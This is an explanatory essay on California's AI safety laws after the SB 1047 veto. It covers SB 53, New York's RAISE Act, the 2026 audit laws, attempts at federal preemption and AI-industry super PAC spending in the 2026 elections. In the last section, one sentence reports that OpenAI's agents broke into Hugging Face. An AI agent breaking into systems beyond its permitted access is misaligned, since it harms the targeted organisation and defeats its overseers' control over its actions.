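Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published their report in June 2025. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), its recommendations covered how to base policy on evidence, balance transparency against security, and determine how much regulation was appropriate. The three described their principle as "trust but verify".

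On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that the act adopted key elements of the expert report. Another firm, Steptoe, notes that the act left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits found in earlier proposals.

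| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a computing threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with more detailed disclosure if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Publish a framework explaining how the company uses recognized standards and manages risk |
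| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute, if funded | A consortium to plan CalCompute |

Alexander was wrong to doubt that a law would follow, but he was right that Newsom had no plan for a stricter bill that covered small models. SB 53 applies to models trained with a large amount of computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) adds that the most detailed duties fall only on companies with large revenues. Newsom thus signed a law that mostly doesn't cover small, specialized models, although he had criticized SB 1047 for the same omission.

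This makes it unlikely that model size was his decisive objection. He could answer that a disclosure law creates less of a false sense of security than one that promises to prevent disasters, and that he now had an expert report to rely on. The second answer is somewhat persuasive, because he had asked for evidence in 2024, commissioned the report, and signed a bill based on it. But the simplest reading of the table is that he objected to what SB 1047 would have made companies do and to what a court could have done to them afterward.

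### A similar sales pitch for a smaller law

The language used to promote SB 1047 and SB 53 differed less than the bills' contents. Wiener's office had promoted SB 1047 as "common sense, first-in-the-nation safeguards", and in 2025 Newsom's office promised "commonsense guardrails" in "first-in-the-nation" legislation. Both bills were presented as protecting innovation. But SB 53's title put transparency first, and Newsom's announcement mentioned "online safety" and public trust without using the word "catastrophic", even though the law requires companies to explain how they assess catastrophic risk.

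Supporters of SB 53 again described the bill in different ways. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that a coalition of more than 20 tech and youth safety groups, organized largely by Encode, again compared AI to social media in a letter to Newsom. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) gave the public computing cluster as much prominence as the transparency rules.

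Business groups also opposed SB 53, and some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that industry money alone could not secure a veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill this time, so the companies were more openly divided.

Industry pressure may still have shaped SB 53 as it was being drafted. Bloomberg Law reports that after the veto, Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. A legislator who has seen one bill fail will leave out whatever he thinks the governor or the governor's friends won't accept, so the industry benefits from its earlier lobbying even when it loses the next vote.

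### New York's law and California's audits

New York passed its own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores spearheaded. It requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as new viruses or attacks on nuclear plants that could injure more than 50 people (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Associated Press).

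Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting duties and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political group, supported the act after these changes, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. California also ended up with a milder law than its author had first proposed, but there Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a narrower one a year later.

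In September 2026 California returned to audits, which SB 53 had left out. Newsom signed two laws on them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that independently assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain audits.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and says the bill carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The new laws mostly regulate auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire one.

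OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California the next year, since federal legislation had stalled.

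Newsom's agenda was also broadening. At the end of that month he signed new worker protections, announced in Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A year earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers when they used AI to hire or fire people.

### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of SB 1047 had often said that Congress should handle AI safety. In 2025, some of them tried to stop states from regulating it at all. NOTUS reports that Congress twice considered limits on state AI laws that year, and that both attempts failed because members of both parties objected.

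President Trump later proposed a framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules so that Congress could set a national standard. The framework would nullify laws like the RAISE Act. But Brown and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that Congress had done little to write the standard, so preemption then would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

The White House also urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia kept campaigning for AI rules and against the influence of "tech oligarch money". By 2026, some defenders of state AI laws were Republicans defying their own party's president, although SB 1047's opponents had portrayed that bill as a product of Democratic Sacramento.

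### Money on both sides

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna.

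A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. It favors stronger safeguards and opposes preemption without adequate federal rules. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, told the Associated Press that the effort had by then raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations.

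Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 1047, traces this contest to Anthropic's support for state laws. "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" without it, he told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He thinks the committees are partly sending a message to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning them that they will become targets if they push for regulation without the industry's input and Public First promising them help.

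When SB 1047 was debated in 2024, a politician who sided with the majority on AI safety could expect little in return, because few voters would notice. A well-funded group that does notice can partly make up for the lack of voters who care about the issue.

### Which allies did the safety movement choose?

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters warned that the industry had rejected the mildest deal it would ever get. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a single large bill that would also address the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Dean Ball instead advised a series of smaller, separate measures.

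California's laws followed Ball's advice quite closely. SB 53 dealt with transparency and whistleblowers, and the audit laws came separately a year later.

In elections, the movement looked for allies in both parties. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives formed a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members, progressives and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). That is close to the alliance Ball had feared. But Public First Action also announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. Public First ran ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, because he seemed to oppose preemption. Leading the Future funded a committee that also supported him.

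### How the authors of AI laws did in 2026

Alex Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in a Democratic primary on June 23, and both networks treated the race as a test. Counts of the money differ because they include different committees:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* has Public First spending about $13 million for Bores and Leading the Future about $8 million against him.
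- Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million.
- Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the committees that favor AI safety.

By any of these counts, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, which weakened his image as an underdog fighting the industry. He said the choice was to "regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't". Leading the Future replied that Anthropic and its investors were buying him a seat. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

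Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so Carson could say before the vote, "We win either way." Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was on Bores's side, but Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, which lends some support to his account.

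Voters who wanted AI safety laws could accept either Bores or Lasher and choose between them on housing, experience or anything else. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether supporting such laws loses a candidate votes.

The other candidates who had written state AI bills did better. Fiefia won his race for the Utah Senate in June. In November San Francisco elected Wiener to Pelosi's seat in Congress over Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News (2026), *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Filings showed at least $18 million of spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan (Zhou and Gilman (2026), *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). In October Public First Action reportedly added $3 million to its earlier spending on Wiener (Zhou (2026), *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress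 with stunning $3 million gift*).

Wiener had represented the city for years and had far more money than Chan, so he didn't need AI as an issue to win. But SB 1047 evidently hadn't ruined his political career, even with Pelosi against him.

### Did the money work?

According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. They then became cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

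Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In California, Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat after a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her opponent. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) says that tech-funded groups mostly won by backing Democrats in safe seats.

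A committee can easily improve its record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main cryptocurrency super PAC, a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Safe winners may still be grateful to their donors, so this spending isn't necessarily wasted, but their victories aren't evidence that voters agreed with the donors about AI.

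NBC News found that the AI groups' ads in the year's first primaries focused on other divisive issues and never mentioned AI. The people paying for the ads evidently didn't think AI would change many votes. Rogelberg reports that in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had grown more than that of any other issue.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

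Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, before most of the events that made AI safety a bigger political issue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, and the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was lower in 2025 than in 2023. Public alarm therefore can't explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024.

SB 53's content explains why Newsom signed it much better than its framing does. The bill dropped the duties that companies had feared most in SB 1047, and it followed a report that Newsom had ordered. The new framing may also have helped, but he never had to decide on a bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's title, so we can't tell how much.

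The federal government had changed too. In 2024 Newsom could point to guidance that a federal institute was preparing. When he signed SB 53, his office cited "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy" as a reason for California to act. Wiener and the Los Angeles Times had made that argument in 2024, but Newsom now had less reason to expect help from Washington.

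Events had a clearer influence in 2026. When Newsom signed the audit bill, McNerney said that people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity". By then OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. But the idea of independent assessments came from the 2025 report, so events probably added urgency to an existing plan. The system Newsom approved was still voluntary, and he has not had to decide again whether a company should be taken to court for failing to take reasonable care with a dangerous model.
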